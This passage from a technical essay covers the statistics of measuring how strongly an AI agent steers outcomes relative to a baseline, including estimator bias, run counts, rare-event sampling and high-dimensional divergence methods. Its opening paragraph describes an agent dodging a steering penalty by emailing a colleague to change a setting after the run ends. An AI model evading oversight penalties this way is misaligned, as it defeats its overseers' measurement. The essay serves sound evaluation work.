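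Choosing which outcomes to record becomes harder once developers train a system to lower its steering score. Turner and colleagues quote Amodei and colleagues' warning that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may express indifference to all the others, so an agent might cause major disruption elsewhere for a tiny advantage. A penalty on recorded steering has the same flaw. If the penalty covers the list of changed files but not outgoing messages, an agent that wants a setting changed can avoid the penalty by emailing a colleague to change it after the run ends. Developers can keep some variables out of training and use them only for checking, but if they keep revising the system until those variables look good too, they are in effect training on them.

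## How far can a finite number of runs mislead?

An evaluator sees only how often each outcome occurred in $N$ runs of the system and $M$ runs of the baseline, not the outcome distributions $P_\pi$ and $P_0$ themselves. The obvious approach is to convert these counts to frequencies and use them in the formulas in place of the true probabilities. For entropy and KL divergence, this "plug-in estimate" is biased in a predictable direction, even if the outcome variable has only a few values.

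Entropy estimated from observed frequencies in a finite number of runs is too low on average. If someone tosses a fair coin twice, the tosses match half the time, and the estimate is 0 bits. When they differ, the estimate is 1 bit. The average estimate is 0.5 bits, although the coin's true entropy is 1 bit.

*Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) derives the size of the error. The true probabilities of the $K$ outcomes are $p$, and their frequencies in $N$ runs are $\hat p$.

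1. The entropy of the frequencies is $H(\hat p)=-\sum_k\hat p_k\ln p_k-D(\hat p\,\|\,p)$. The first term averages to the true entropy $H(p)$, so the estimate falls short by the average of $D(\hat p\,\|\,p)$.
2. If $N$ is much larger than $K$, this divergence is about half of $\sum_k(\hat p_k-p_k)^2/p_k$.
3. The variance of $\hat p_k$ is $p_k(1-p_k)/N$, so the sum averages $\sum_k(1-p_k)/N=(K-1)/N$.

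The estimate is therefore too low by about $(K-1)/(2N)$ nats. With eight outcomes and 50 runs, that is 0.07 nats, or 0.10 bits.

KL divergence comes out too high, because random differences between two sets of runs look like steering. Even if the system and the baseline are identical, the plug-in estimate averages about

$$\frac{K-1}{2}\left(\frac1N+\frac1M\right)\text{ nats}.$$

With eight outcomes and 50 runs of each policy, this is 0.14 nats, or 0.20 bits. Total variation has the same problem. If the eight outcomes are equally likely, two identical policies will appear about 0.21 apart.

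Entropy reduction is less vulnerable. If the same outcomes are possible under both policies and each policy has the same number of runs, the two entropy estimates are too low by about the same amount, so the errors roughly cancel. Estimates of mutual information can be too high or too low, as Paninski points out. Over 50 nights on the earlier server, a blind policy that used all four moves would appear to use about 0.13 bits of information about the four conditions. The server agent always makes the same move in the same condition, so the estimate of its 1.57 bits would be about 0.04 bits too low.

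### Outcomes missing from the baseline's runs

Fifty baseline runs have about a 1% chance of missing at least one of eight equally likely outcomes. If the system reaches a missing outcome even once, the plug-in KL divergence is infinite. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) note in *Estimation of KL Divergence* that this possibility makes the estimate's average infinite too. The 0.20-bit figure therefore applies only to comparisons where the baseline runs include every outcome.

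The usual remedy is to add a small constant $c$ to each of the baseline's counts $m_k$:

$$\hat q_k=\frac{m_k+c}{M+Kc}.$$

Common choices are $c=1$ (Laplace's rule) and $c=\tfrac12$ (the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule). Smoothing has the same effect as adding $Kc$ baseline runs, spread evenly over the outcomes. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) warns that a poor choice of constants can do worse than no smoothing.

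Suppose a system always reaches an outcome that the baseline never reached in 50 runs. With eight possible outcomes, the estimate is 5.9 bits for $c=1$, 6.8 for $c=\tfrac12$ and 12.3 for $c=0.01$. If the evaluator had listed 1,000 possible outcomes, $c=1$ would give 10.0 bits from the same runs. An evaluator who reports a smoothed score should therefore also report the constant and the list of outcomes.

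No formula can remove this dependence. Suppose the system succeeds half the time, and the baseline succeeds either once in a million runs or once in a trillion. The KL divergence is 9.0 bits in the first case and 18.9 in the second, but a thousand baseline runs will almost certainly contain no successes in either. Bu and colleagues prove that, for any number of runs, there are pairs of baselines that we can't tell apart from the data but whose divergences differ by an arbitrarily large amount.

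Accurate estimates become possible if the evaluator knows that the system makes no outcome more than $f$ times as likely as the baseline does. With $K$ outcomes, the smoothed estimate then needs many more than $K$ runs of the system and many more than $Kf$ of the baseline. Bu and colleagues' best estimator reduces both requirements by a factor of about $\log K$. With either estimator, the baseline usually needs more runs than the system, whereas many evaluators would give the system more.

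Another option is a measure that can't be infinite, such as total variation or the mutual information between the outcome and the coin flip that picks the policy (the Jensen–Shannon divergence). Both saturate when steering is strong.

### Corrections for too few runs

The Miller–Madow correction adds $(\hat K-1)/(2N)$ nats to the estimated entropy, where $\hat K$ is the number of different outcomes observed. With eight outcomes and 50 runs, this removes nearly all the error. It works much less well when there are about as many outcomes as runs. With 500 equally likely outcomes and 500 runs, Paninski's formulas imply that the estimate is 0.83 bits too low before the correction and 0.37 after it. Repeated experiments would give almost the same wrong answer, so standard error bars would be far too narrow.

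*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares several corrections to estimates of mutual information in neural networks. In the networks with plenty of data, the Miller–Madow correction lowered the estimate by only 0.11 bits on average. In those with sparse data, it subtracted an average of 3.74 bits from an estimate of 2.59, leaving −1.15 bits, which is impossible because mutual information cannot be negative. Corrections based on coverage also failed, but less obviously.

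Coverage is the share of the total probability that belongs to outcomes already observed. A common rule estimates the missing share as the fraction of runs whose outcome occurred exactly once. If five of 50 runs ended in such outcomes, unseen outcomes probably account for about 10% of the probability. Coverage-based estimators use this estimate to adjust the entropy, but outcomes that occurred once provide little information about whether the missing 10% belongs to one outcome or a thousand.

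Bayesian estimators remove the need to choose a single smoothing constant. *Bayesian estimation of the Kullback-Leibler divergence for categorical sytems* (2023) averages over many constants for each policy, giving more weight to those that fit the observed counts. A fixed constant can strongly favor some values of the divergence before any runs are observed, so the method aims for a prior that is nearly uniform over the possible values. With few runs, though, any Bayesian estimate still depends heavily on its prior.

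### What would a score of zero look like?

A permutation test measures the size of the false signal directly. The evaluator pools the runs of the system and the baseline, shuffles the labels, and recalculates the score, repeating this thousands of times. Because the shuffled labels don't depend on which policy produced each run, the resulting scores show what to expect from two identical policies. If the evaluator ran both policies from each starting state, they have to swap labels only within each pair of runs from the same state.

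With eight outcomes and 50 runs of each policy, the shuffled scores average about 0.20 bits, and about 5% exceed 0.41 bits. A measured score of 0.35 bits is weak evidence of steering, because about one shuffle in ten scores at least that high. These figures come from the chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. When the policies are identical, $2\hat D/(1/N+1/M)$ approximately follows this distribution, with $\hat D$ in nats.

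In *A Kullback–Leibler divergence test for multivariate extremes*, Engelke, Naveau and Zhou (2026) prove the corresponding result for the sum of the two KL divergences, which they use to test whether two sets of extreme events, such as heavy rainfall in different seasons, follow the same pattern. They also estimate the zero point by repeatedly splitting one sample in half and comparing the halves. In simulations, the spread of scores from these splits matched the true spread well.

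The test's ability to detect a difference also depends on the number of outcomes. In one simulation by Engelke and colleagues, dividing the extreme events into two categories hid the difference completely because both distributions were symmetric. Detection improved quickly with more categories and levelled off at four or five. Too many categories would leave only a few events in each and make the score noisy.

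Subtracting the average shuffled score is a reasonable correction if the two policies are nearly the same. It is less reliable when the system steers strongly, because the error then also depends on how rarely the baseline reaches the outcomes the system favours. The test shows only that the policies differ, so the evaluator still needs an interval for the size of the difference.

A bootstrap interval comes from repeatedly drawing $N$ runs at random, with replacement, from the $N$ observed ones, doing the same for the baseline, and recalculating the score. For KL divergence, the simple version fails because resampling adds the false signal a second time. If two identical policies score 0.20 bits when the true value is zero, the resampled scores average about 0.40. None of them can be negative, so an interval made from the middle 95% will practically never include zero. Subtracting this increase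 of about 0.20 from the original score gives the right answer here. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) applies a correction of this kind to entropy and to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which suits resampling because it is always finite.

A bootstrap cannot produce an outcome that is missing from the original runs. If the baseline never succeeded in those runs, it never succeeds in any resample, and the interval does not reflect the uncertainty about its success rate.

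### When the baseline almost never succeeds

Suppose a system always succeeds and the baseline fails in all of its $M$ runs. If the baseline's success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^M$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$ of about $3/M$ with 95% confidence. For 1,000 runs the limit is 0.299%, so the KL divergence, which here equals the system's optimization power, is at least $-\log_2 0.00299=8.4$ bits, but the runs set no upper limit on it.

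The system's own success rate is also uncertain. If it succeeded in all 50 of its runs, we can use a 97.5% confidence limit on each policy's success rate, so that both limits hold together with at least 95% confidence. The system then succeeds at least 92.9% of the time and the baseline at most 0.37%, which guarantees only 7.1 bits.

Doubling the number of baseline runs adds one bit to the limit. Showing that a perfect system steers by at least 20 bits would take about 3.1 million baseline runs, and all of them would have to fail.

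Staged simulation can measure much smaller probabilities by dividing a rare success into a series of more likely steps. For progress levels $L_1,\dots,L_n$, where $L_n$ is success and each level requires passing the one before, the probability is

$$p=P(L_1)\,P(L_2\mid L_1)\cdots P(L_n\mid L_{n-1}).$$

The evaluator saves the runs that reach the first level, restarts many copies from there, and repeats this at each level. If a success rate of $2^{-20}$ divides into ten steps with a 25% chance each, 1,000 runs per step would ideally give a standard error of 0.25 bits. Getting the same precision by running the baseline from start to finish would take about 35 million runs.

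To use this method on an agent's environment, the evaluator must be able to save and restore the complete state, and the copies must make new random choices after each restart. The evaluator also needs a measure of progress. A baseline that has found the login page may be closer to deleting a database than one that hasn't, but a baseline that types random passwords shows no progress until it gets one right.

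In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) show how much the progress measure matters. Their method pauses a language model partway through its responses, groups similar drafts, and copies some while dropping others. It adjusts the weights of the copies so each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is correct on average with any grouping, but poor grouping makes it very noisy.

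In one test, a small model completed a children's story, and the rare event was a toxic ending. About a million ordinary samples gave a reference probability of $1.24\times10^{-5}$. With 14,336 drafts and random grouping, the method returned zero in 91% of its trials, while ordinary sampling with the same number of drafts would return zero about 84% of the time. Grouping by the toxicity of the text so far was also less efficient than ordinary sampling. The best method in the main comparison used the model's internal activations early in the story and toxicity later. It was 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, but the standard deviation between trials was still larger than the estimate.

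In importance sampling, the evaluator samples from an altered policy that succeeds more often, then reweights the results to match the original. Wu and Hilton found in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) that, in small language models, this did better than extrapolating from typical activations, and both beat ordinary sampling. But Parulekar and Liu report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that for probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, searches for suitable inputs often find none, which gives an estimate of zero. Their staged method searches the model's activations instead. It returns zero less often, but it relies on a fitted model of which activations are typical, and errors in the fitted model carry over into the estimate.

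Importance sampling can also fail if the evaluator changes the definition of success after sampling, because the altered policy may rarely produce the outcomes that now count. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling from another story prompt. For the widest definition, two methods using altered sampling were off by about 60%, while the staged versions using internal activations were off by 1% to 2%.

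An error in the estimated baseline probability matters less once the evaluator converts the probability to bits. If a system always succeeds, an estimate that is off by a factor of two changes its score by only 1 bit, but an estimate of zero makes the score infinite.

### The limit on guaranteed scores

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that without further assumptions, no statistical method can guarantee a lower bound on mutual information much larger than the logarithm of the number of runs. If a method's lower bound is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the true distribution, then with $N\ge50$ runs that bound is at most $2\ln N+5$ nats at least 96% of the time. This limit is 27 bits for 1,000 runs and 47 bits for a million. It also applies to neural and nearest-neighbour estimators, if they carry the same 99%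 guarantee.

Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, and samples that never repeat reveal little about how large that entropy is. If 1,000 runs all produce different files, the system might be choosing from 100 million equally likely files, which would mean an entropy of 26.6 bits and only a 0.5% chance of a repeat. A system with thousands of bits of entropy would also fit this pattern. The runs can't distinguish the two cases, so a cautious estimate can't be much higher than 26.6 bits.

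For KL divergence, the limit is $\ln N$ nats, or $\log_2N$ bits, where $N$ is now the number of *baseline* runs. It holds even if the evaluator knows the system's outcome distribution exactly. The proof imagines a decoy baseline:

1. The decoy copies the system in a random $1/N$ of its runs and acts like the real baseline in the rest.
2. The decoy therefore gives every outcome at least $1/N$ of the probability that the system gives it, so the system's divergence from the decoy is at most $\ln N$. If the method is wrong with probability at most $\delta$, it can report more than $\ln N$ on the decoy's runs with probability at most $\delta$.
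3. The chance that the decoy never copies the system in $N$ runs is $(1-1/N)^N$, which is at least a quarter. Its runs then follow the same distribution as the real baseline's.
4. The method can therefore report more than $\ln N$ on the real baseline's runs with probability at most $4\delta$.

With 1,000 baseline runs, the limit is 10.0 bits. The simple calculation for a baseline that never succeeds gave 8.4 bits, so a better statistical method could add little.

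Assumptions about the outcomes can remove the limit. For mutual information, knowing that the variables have few possible values is enough, because the true amount must then be small. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a very conservative formula for this case. Under that formula, guaranteeing an estimate of the server agent's mutual information to within half a bit, with 95% confidence, would take about 23,500 nights. For KL divergence, knowing that there are few outcomes is not enough, because the limit still applies to the baselines that succeed once in a million or a trillion runs, which have only two outcomes.

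An evaluator who can calculate the baseline's probabilities, as with random guesses at the 50-bit password, doesn't need any baseline runs. Assuming a shape for the distributions also reduces the number of runs needed. The timestamps of the two bug-fixing models differed by 26 bits, and 50 runs of each would estimate this with a standard error of about 4 bits if the times follow bell curves of equal width. But the estimate depends on the far tails of those curves, where none of the 50 runs would fall.

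Staged simulation avoids this limit by using knowledge of how the environment works. Suppose every route to deleting a database passes through an administrator page, and the evaluator can start runs from that page. If 1,000 baseline runs from the start never reach the page, and 1,000 more from the page never delete the database, the 97.5% upper bounds on the two probabilities multiply to about one in 74,000. A system that always deletes the database then steers by at least 16.2 bits, compared with 9.4 bits from 2,000 ordinary runs with no deletions. This guarantee fails if there is another route, or if what happens after the page depends on how the baseline got there.

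Evaluators can also use an estimate of mutual information that isn't guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound. McAllester and Stratos propose fitting one probability model to one variable alone and another to that variable given the other, then subtracting the estimated conditional entropy from the estimated unconditional entropy. On artificial data with 106 nats of mutual information, the method estimated 104.

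### How many runs are enough?

In the simplest design, an evaluator runs the system and the baseline the same number of times, with all runs independent, and records only success or failure. The table gives the number of runs of *each* policy needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference with Fisher's exact test at the two-sided 5% level. The last column gives the number needed to estimate the KL divergence with a standard error of 5% of its value.

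| KL divergence (bits) | Baseline's success rate | System's success rate | Runs to detect | Runs to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 68.4% | About 120 | About 22,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 12 | About 830 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 100% | 4 | About 8,500 |

Strong steering is easy to detect. Suppose the system succeeds in all four of its runs and the baseline fails in all four. If the two policies were identical, a split this extreme, in either direction, would occur by luck only 2.9% of the time. Measuring the size of strong steering is much harder, because the evaluator has to wait for the baseline to succeed several times, and it would succeed only about eight times in 8,500 runs. Weak steering also takes many runs to measure, because both success rates must be very accurate to give an accurate estimate of the small difference between them.

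If the evaluator records eight outcomes instead of two, detecting 0.1 bits takes about 210 runs of each policy, because differences can arise by chance in more ways. Recording more outcomes is still worthwhile if it reveals enough additional steering. Testing 40 variables at once, with the stricter threshold of 0.125% for each, raises the number of runs needed to detect 0.1 bits in a success rate from 120 to about 250. For 10 bits, the number rises only from four to seven.

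## What changes when outcomes are texts, files and long histories?

Suppose a system and a baseline each write 1,000 reports, and no two of the 2,000 are the same. As with the disk images earlier, comparing the batches by counting identical reports gives a total variation distance of 1 and an infinite KL divergence, even if both batches came from the same policy. Shuffling the labels doesn't help, because every shuffle gives the same two figures.

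Counting also treats two wordings of the same fact as different outcomes. For example, a text game may describe the same position as "the agent is at (1,2)" or "located at x=1, y=2" (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025, *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*). When outcomes never repeat, an estimator has to use similar outcomes as evidence about each other, so its estimate depends on how similarity is defined.

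### Distances between neighbours

If each outcome is a list of $d$ numbers, an evaluator can compare how closely the two policies' outcomes crowd around a point. For the system's $i$-th run, let $\rho_i$ be the distance to the nearest other system run and $\nu_i$ the distance to the nearest baseline run. The density near a point is roughly the share of runs in a small ball around it, divided by the ball's volume, which grows as the $d$-th power of its radius. With $N$ system runs and $M$ baseline runs, this gives

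$$\log_2\frac{P_\pi(y_i)}{P_0(y_i)}\approx d\log_2\frac{\nu_i}{\rho_i}+\log_2\frac{M}{N-1}.$$

Averaging this over the system's runs estimates the KL divergence. *A New Estimator of Kullback–Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (2026) describes the general version, which uses the $k$-th nearest neighbour. For example, if outcomes are two-dimensional and each policy has many runs, an outcome whose nearest baseline neighbour is twice as far away as its nearest system neighbour is about four times as likely under the system, and contributes 2 bits.

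The factor $d$ magnifies errors. In 500 dimensions, a 1% error in one of the distances changes that run's contribution by 7.2 bits. The method also assumes that the density is uniform inside each ball, but in many dimensions even the nearest neighbour is far away, so the balls are large. *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (2016) proves that the related entropy estimator's errors shrink at the usual statistical rate of $1/\sqrt N$ in only one or two dimensions. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, put the practical limit for traditional methods at about ten dimensions. If each coordinate spans ten times the width of the smallest feature that matters, the samples have to fill ten billion cells in ten dimensions.

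KSG, the standard nearest-neighbour estimator of mutual information, has the same difficulty. It compares neighbours in the joint space of the two variables with neighbours in each variable separately.

### Training a classifier to tell the policies apart

A classifier can learn which features distinguish the system's outcomes from the baseline's. The evaluator trains it on equal numbers of runs from the two policies. If it gives outcome $y$ a probability $c(y)$ of coming from the system, the odds $c(y)/(1-c(y))$ estimate the ratio $P_\pi(y)/P_0(y)$. Averaging the logarithm of these odds over fresh system runs estimates the KL divergence. For example, an outcome with $c(y) = 0.8$ has odds of four to one and contributes 2 bits.

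The classifier's odds become unreliable when the policies' outcomes barely overlap. In the earlier bug-fixing example, the agent took 90 seconds on average and the earlier model 60, both with a standard deviation of 5. The true log-odds rise by 1.2 natural-log units per second, which gives the correct 26 bits. But with 50 runs of each, there is at least a 97% chance that all the agent's runs are slower than all the earlier model's. A classifier with twice the correct slope then fits the data even better and reports 52 bits. Steeper slopes keep improving the fit, so any limit on the slope has to come from how the evaluator trains the classifier.

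*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) describes this failure for two well-separated bell curves. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that classifiers typically work well up to a KL divergence of about 20 nats, or 29 bits. Beyond that, exponentially more data reduced the error only linearly in its example. Its remedy is to place a series of intermediate distributions between those of the two policies. A classifier compares each neighbouring pair, and the evaluator adds up the log-ratios, much as staged simulation multiplies the probabilities of successive steps.

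### Neural bounds and their ceilings

Other methods train a network to push up a lower bound on the divergence. For any function $T$ that gives each outcome a score,

$$D(P_\pi\|P_0)\ \ge\ \mathbb E_\pi[T]-\ln\mathbb E_0\big[e^T\big]\quad\text{nats}.$$

The gap between the two sides can't be negative because it is a KL divergence, from $P_\pi$ to the distribution we get by multiplying each baseline probability by $e^T$ and rescaling the results to add up to one. The estimator MINE trains a network to find the best $T$.

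The second average is hard to estimate because a few rare baseline runs with very high scores dominate it. Song and Ermon (2019) show in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that this happens even when the network has found the perfect $T$. The true average of $e^T$ is then 1, but its average over $M$ baseline runs has a variance of at least $(e^D-1)/M$. For a divergence of 10 nats and 1,000 runs, the standard deviation is at least 4.7. Most samples miss the rare runs, so the second term comes out too low and the estimate too high. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) note in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that MINE's estimate from a finite sample is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

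InfoNCE is more stable but can't report large values. It places one system outcome, $y_1$, in a line-up with $K-1$ baseline outcomes. A network gives each outcome a positive score $r$, and the estimate is

$$\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{r(y_1)}{\frac1K\sum_j r(y_j)}\right]=\log_2K+\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{r(y_1)}{\sum_j r(y_j)}\right].$$

The last fraction is at most 1, because its numerator is one of the positive terms in its denominator. Its logarithm is therefore at most zero, so the estimate can't exceed $\log_2K$. A line-up of 512 outcomes gives at most 9 bits, however different the policies are, and an estimate of 20 bits requires more than a million outcomes.

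Readings fall short well before they reach this ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that, for a true divergence of $D$ bits, InfoNCE reports at most

$$D-\log_2\left(1+\frac{2^D-1}{K}\right).$$

If the true value is 2 bits, the estimate is at most 1.19 bits with a line-up of four and 1.93 with a line-up of 64. By the same formula, a true value of 9 bits gives an estimate of at most 8.0 with a line-up of 512. Ryu and colleagues reduce this error by adding line-ups that contain no system outcome. The network then has to learn the actual probability ratio, which plain InfoNCE learns only up to a constant factor. The evaluator can then average the log-ratios directly, but the result is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

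InfoNCE's guarantee also requires the outcomes in the line-up to be independent. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) shows that when they are dependent, the estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information. An evaluator who fills line-ups with successive steps from one run therefore loses the guarantee.

The difference between two lower bounds is also not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true difference. Effective empowerment, for example, is the information that the current state and action together provide about a later state, minus the information that the current state alone provides. Suppose the true values are 6 and 5 bits, a difference of 1 bit. Estimates of 5.5 and 3 bits are both valid lower bounds, but their difference is 2.5 bits, because underestimating the second term raises the result. Song and colleagues subtract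 two scores from networks trained with InfoNCE, and they acknowledge that the remaining error may not vanish when line-ups are finite. A guaranteed lower bound on the difference would need an *upper* bound on the second term.

### When have the estimates held up?

Researchers test these methods on artificial data whose mutual information they know. In one test by Abdelaleem and colleagues, two 500-dimensional variables shared 4 bits of mutual information. All 4 bits came from ten hidden dimensions, which random neural networks had spread across the 500.

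| Estimator | Estimate from 256 samples (bits) | Estimate from 16,384 samples (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, with added checks | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| GAN-DIME, which averages a classifier's log-ratios | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| LMI, which compresses each variable first | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| MINDE-C, which uses diffusion models | Failed | 131 |

KSG gave between 1 and 2.8 bits, depending on the settings. InfoNCE's strong result from 256 samples depended on the small number of hidden dimensions. With 100 hidden dimensions and the same 4 bits, InfoNCE recovered only part of the information even from about 100,000 samples. With 500 hidden dimensions, no estimate was reliable, because each dimension carried only 0.008 bits.

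Real outcomes have no known answer to compare an estimate against, so Abdelaleem and colleagues add a check. They divide the data into two parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and see how the estimate changes. If it changes linearly, they extrapolate to unlimited data. Otherwise, they report a failure. The check is useful but can miss errors. GAN-DIME's estimate of 1.1 bits formally passed the linearity test even though the points visibly departed from a line, and InfoNCE's estimate of 3.7 bits had a stated error of only 0.1.

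The ranking of methods changes with the data. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) found no overall winner among nearest-neighbour, neural-bound and diffusion methods. Nearest-neighbour methods did best in a few dimensions and needed the least computation. MINDE-C, which did badly in the table, did much better with 64 dimensions and 100,000 samples, recovering about 100 of 128 nats for variables that followed bell curves. Stretching each coordinate so that its values were evenly spread reduced this to about 50. The stretching doesn't change the mutual information, so the whole drop is estimation error.

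*InfoBridge* (2025) tested estimators on variables with 20 to 160 dimensions, using 100,000 training samples. MINE and InfoNCE were inaccurate when mutual information was high, and the paper's own method came closest to the true values. Few agent evaluations have close to 100,000 runs. Small samples are a problem even for simpler methods, and *MIST* (2025) reports that about 500 samples were too few for KSG to meet some accuracy targets.

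Song and Ermon propose consistency tests that don't require knowing the true value, and evaluators can adapt them to steering. Comparing one half of the baseline's runs with the other half should give a score of zero. Recording more about each run shouldn't lower the score. Treating two independent runs as a single outcome should double the KL divergence. On images, none of the estimators that Song and Ermon examined passed all their tests. Those that estimate the probability ratio directly, such as MINE and InfoNCE, did poorly on the doubling test when the mutual information was high.

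### Embeddings decide what can be measured

Mutual information can be easy to estimate from compressed data even when estimates from the raw data fail. In tests by Foresti and colleagues, neural bounds failed completely on pairs of raw colour photographs. After a network had reduced each photograph to 16 numbers, MINE and InfoNCE were off by at most 0.03 nats, for true values of up to 2.3 nats. KSG, a nearest-neighbour method, was off by at most 0.01 nats, but another nearest-neighbour method returned zero every time.

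Such a list of numbers is an embedding, and the network that produces it is an encoder. Text encoders usually give passages with similar meanings similar embeddings, so the two descriptions of a player's position would have nearly the same one. An embedding is therefore a coarser outcome variable than the full text, and by the data-processing inequality its true KL divergence can't exceed that of the full texts.

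Comparing embeddings can't reveal changes that the encoder ignores. If an agent changes one digit of the bank account number on an invoice, the embedding may hardly change, and the evaluator will probably find no steering. With an encoder that is sensitive to style, a system that only writes more formally could get a high score. The photographs were an easy case because each pair shared only its subject, such as a cat or a lorry, and the embeddings preserved it. An evaluator looking for unexpected changes doesn't know which features the encoder has to preserve. Account numbers, amounts and recipients should therefore have their own fields in the record.

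The encoder must also stay the same for both policies, and its training data should exclude the runs it will score, because otherwise it can fit chance differences between the two samples. A simpler method is to have a language model answer fixed questions about each text, such as whether it is a refusal, without being told which policy produced it. The evaluator can then treat the answers as outcomes and count them.

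### Giving up bits for stability

An evaluator who only needs to know whether two policies differ can use measures that stay finite when their outcomes don't overlap.

The simplest is a classifier's accuracy on fresh runs, half of them from each policy. The best possible accuracy is $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, where TV is the total variation distance. In the first example of eight outcomes, TV was 0.805, so the best possible accuracy is about 90%. A real classifier may do worse, so an accuracy of $a$ implies a distance of at least $2a-1$, apart from sampling error. If the classifier identifies 160 of 200 runs correctly, the estimate of this lower bound is 0.6, and its lower 95% confidence limit is about 0.5.

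The classifier's verdict is an outcome with two values. If the classifier is right 80% of the time for each policy, the KL divergence between the two policies' verdicts is 1.2 bits, and the divergence between their full texts must be at least as large. I think this is the safest way to get a figure in bits from a few hundred texts, because the evaluator can put an ordinary confidence interval on the two rates. An accuracy of 50% shows only that this classifier found no difference. The method becomes less sensitive as the number of dimensions grows, because the classifier needs more examples to find the features that matter.

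Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no training. The evaluator chooses a kernel $\kappa$, a function that scores how similar two outcomes are, and compares similarity within each policy with similarity across them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,\kappa(Y,Y')+\mathbb E\,\kappa(Z,Z')-2\,\mathbb E\,\kappa(Y,Z).$$

$Y$ and $Y'$ are outcomes of separate system runs, and $Z$ and $Z'$ are outcomes of separate baseline runs. The kernel determines which differences count. *AgentProv* (2026), which checks whether a provider has swapped the model behind an agent, uses a kernel that is 1 for identical tool choices and 0 otherwise. $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is then the sum of the squared differences between the two policies' choice probabilities. This works for a small set of tools, but if no text ever repeats, the kernel is 0 for every pair of texts, so the estimate would be zero for any two policies.

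*Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares language models' answers by counting the positions at which two texts have the same word-piece. This is more sensitive in small samples, but one extra word at the start can push all the later word-pieces out of line. The measure can also pick up differences that don't matter. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the MMD between two copies of the same model could be quite large, even with a reputable provider. Evaluators should therefore compare the baseline with a second copy of itself as well as with the system.

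*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests in High Dimensions* (2014) shows that MMD shrinks as irrelevant dimensions are added. Suppose a system shifts one normally distributed measurement by one standard deviation, a KL divergence of 0.72 bits. With a common bell-shaped kernel whose width matches the typical distance between runs, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is 0.17. If the evaluator also records 99 similar measurements that the system doesn't affect, the KL divergence stays the same, but $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ falls to 0.003. In the experiments in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023), power fell much more slowly when several kernels were combined.

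The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. When each run produces a single number and both samples have the same number of runs, the evaluator sorts both samples and averages the gaps between matching positions. The distance between the two bug-fixing models is 30 seconds. If their times varied by only 1 second instead of 5, the distance would still be 30 seconds, but the KL divergence would rise from 26 bits to about 650. The distance also depends on the units, so if times were recorded in milliseconds and costs in dollars, the times would dominate the result.

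The ordinary Wasserstein distance needs far too many runs when outcomes have many dimensions. According to *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025), the smallest difference a test can detect shrinks only as $n^{-c/d}$, where $n$ is the number of runs, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $c$ is a constant. The *sliced* version projects the outcomes onto many random directions and averages the one-dimensional distances. It improves with more runs at a rate that doesn't depend on $d$, but a difference confined to one coordinate is small along most directions. For example, a shift of one unit in one of 100 coordinates gives a sliced distance of only 0.08.

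### Adding up a long history

For the complete history of a run, an evaluator may be able to calculate the KL divergence without comparing samples at all. Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened before step $t$, $a_t$ the action, and $o_{t+1}$ what the environment returns. The probability of a history is a product:

$$P_\pi(h)=P(h_1)\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t).$$

The baseline's history has the same starting and environment factors, so they cancel in the ratio. Taking logarithms and averaging over the system's runs gives the chain rule:

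$$D(P_\pi^{\text{history}}\,\|\,P_0^{\text{history}})=\sum_t\mathbb E_\pi\Big[D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big].$$

If both policies are language models whose word probabilities the evaluator can read, the evaluator needs only runs of the system. The evaluator gives each transcript to the baseline model and adds up the differences between the two models' log-probabilities for the system's actions. The limit of $\log_2N$ bits therefore doesn't apply, but the result can still be infinite if the baseline's settings exclude unlikely words that the system uses.

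Suppose a news feed makes 1,000 choices between sports and politics. The baseline picks politics 50% of the time, and the system picks it 55% of the time. Each choice adds 0.0072 bits on average, so the whole history adds 7.2 bits. The total for a single run has a standard deviation of about 4.6 bits, so averaging over 100 runs of the system gives a standard error of about 0.46 bits.

How much of the 7.2 bits the evaluator measures depends on what they record as the outcome. Recording the number of political articles shown keeps all 7.2 bits, while recording only whether most articles were political keeps about 1 bit, because a political majority occurs 49% of the time under the baseline and 99.9% under the system.

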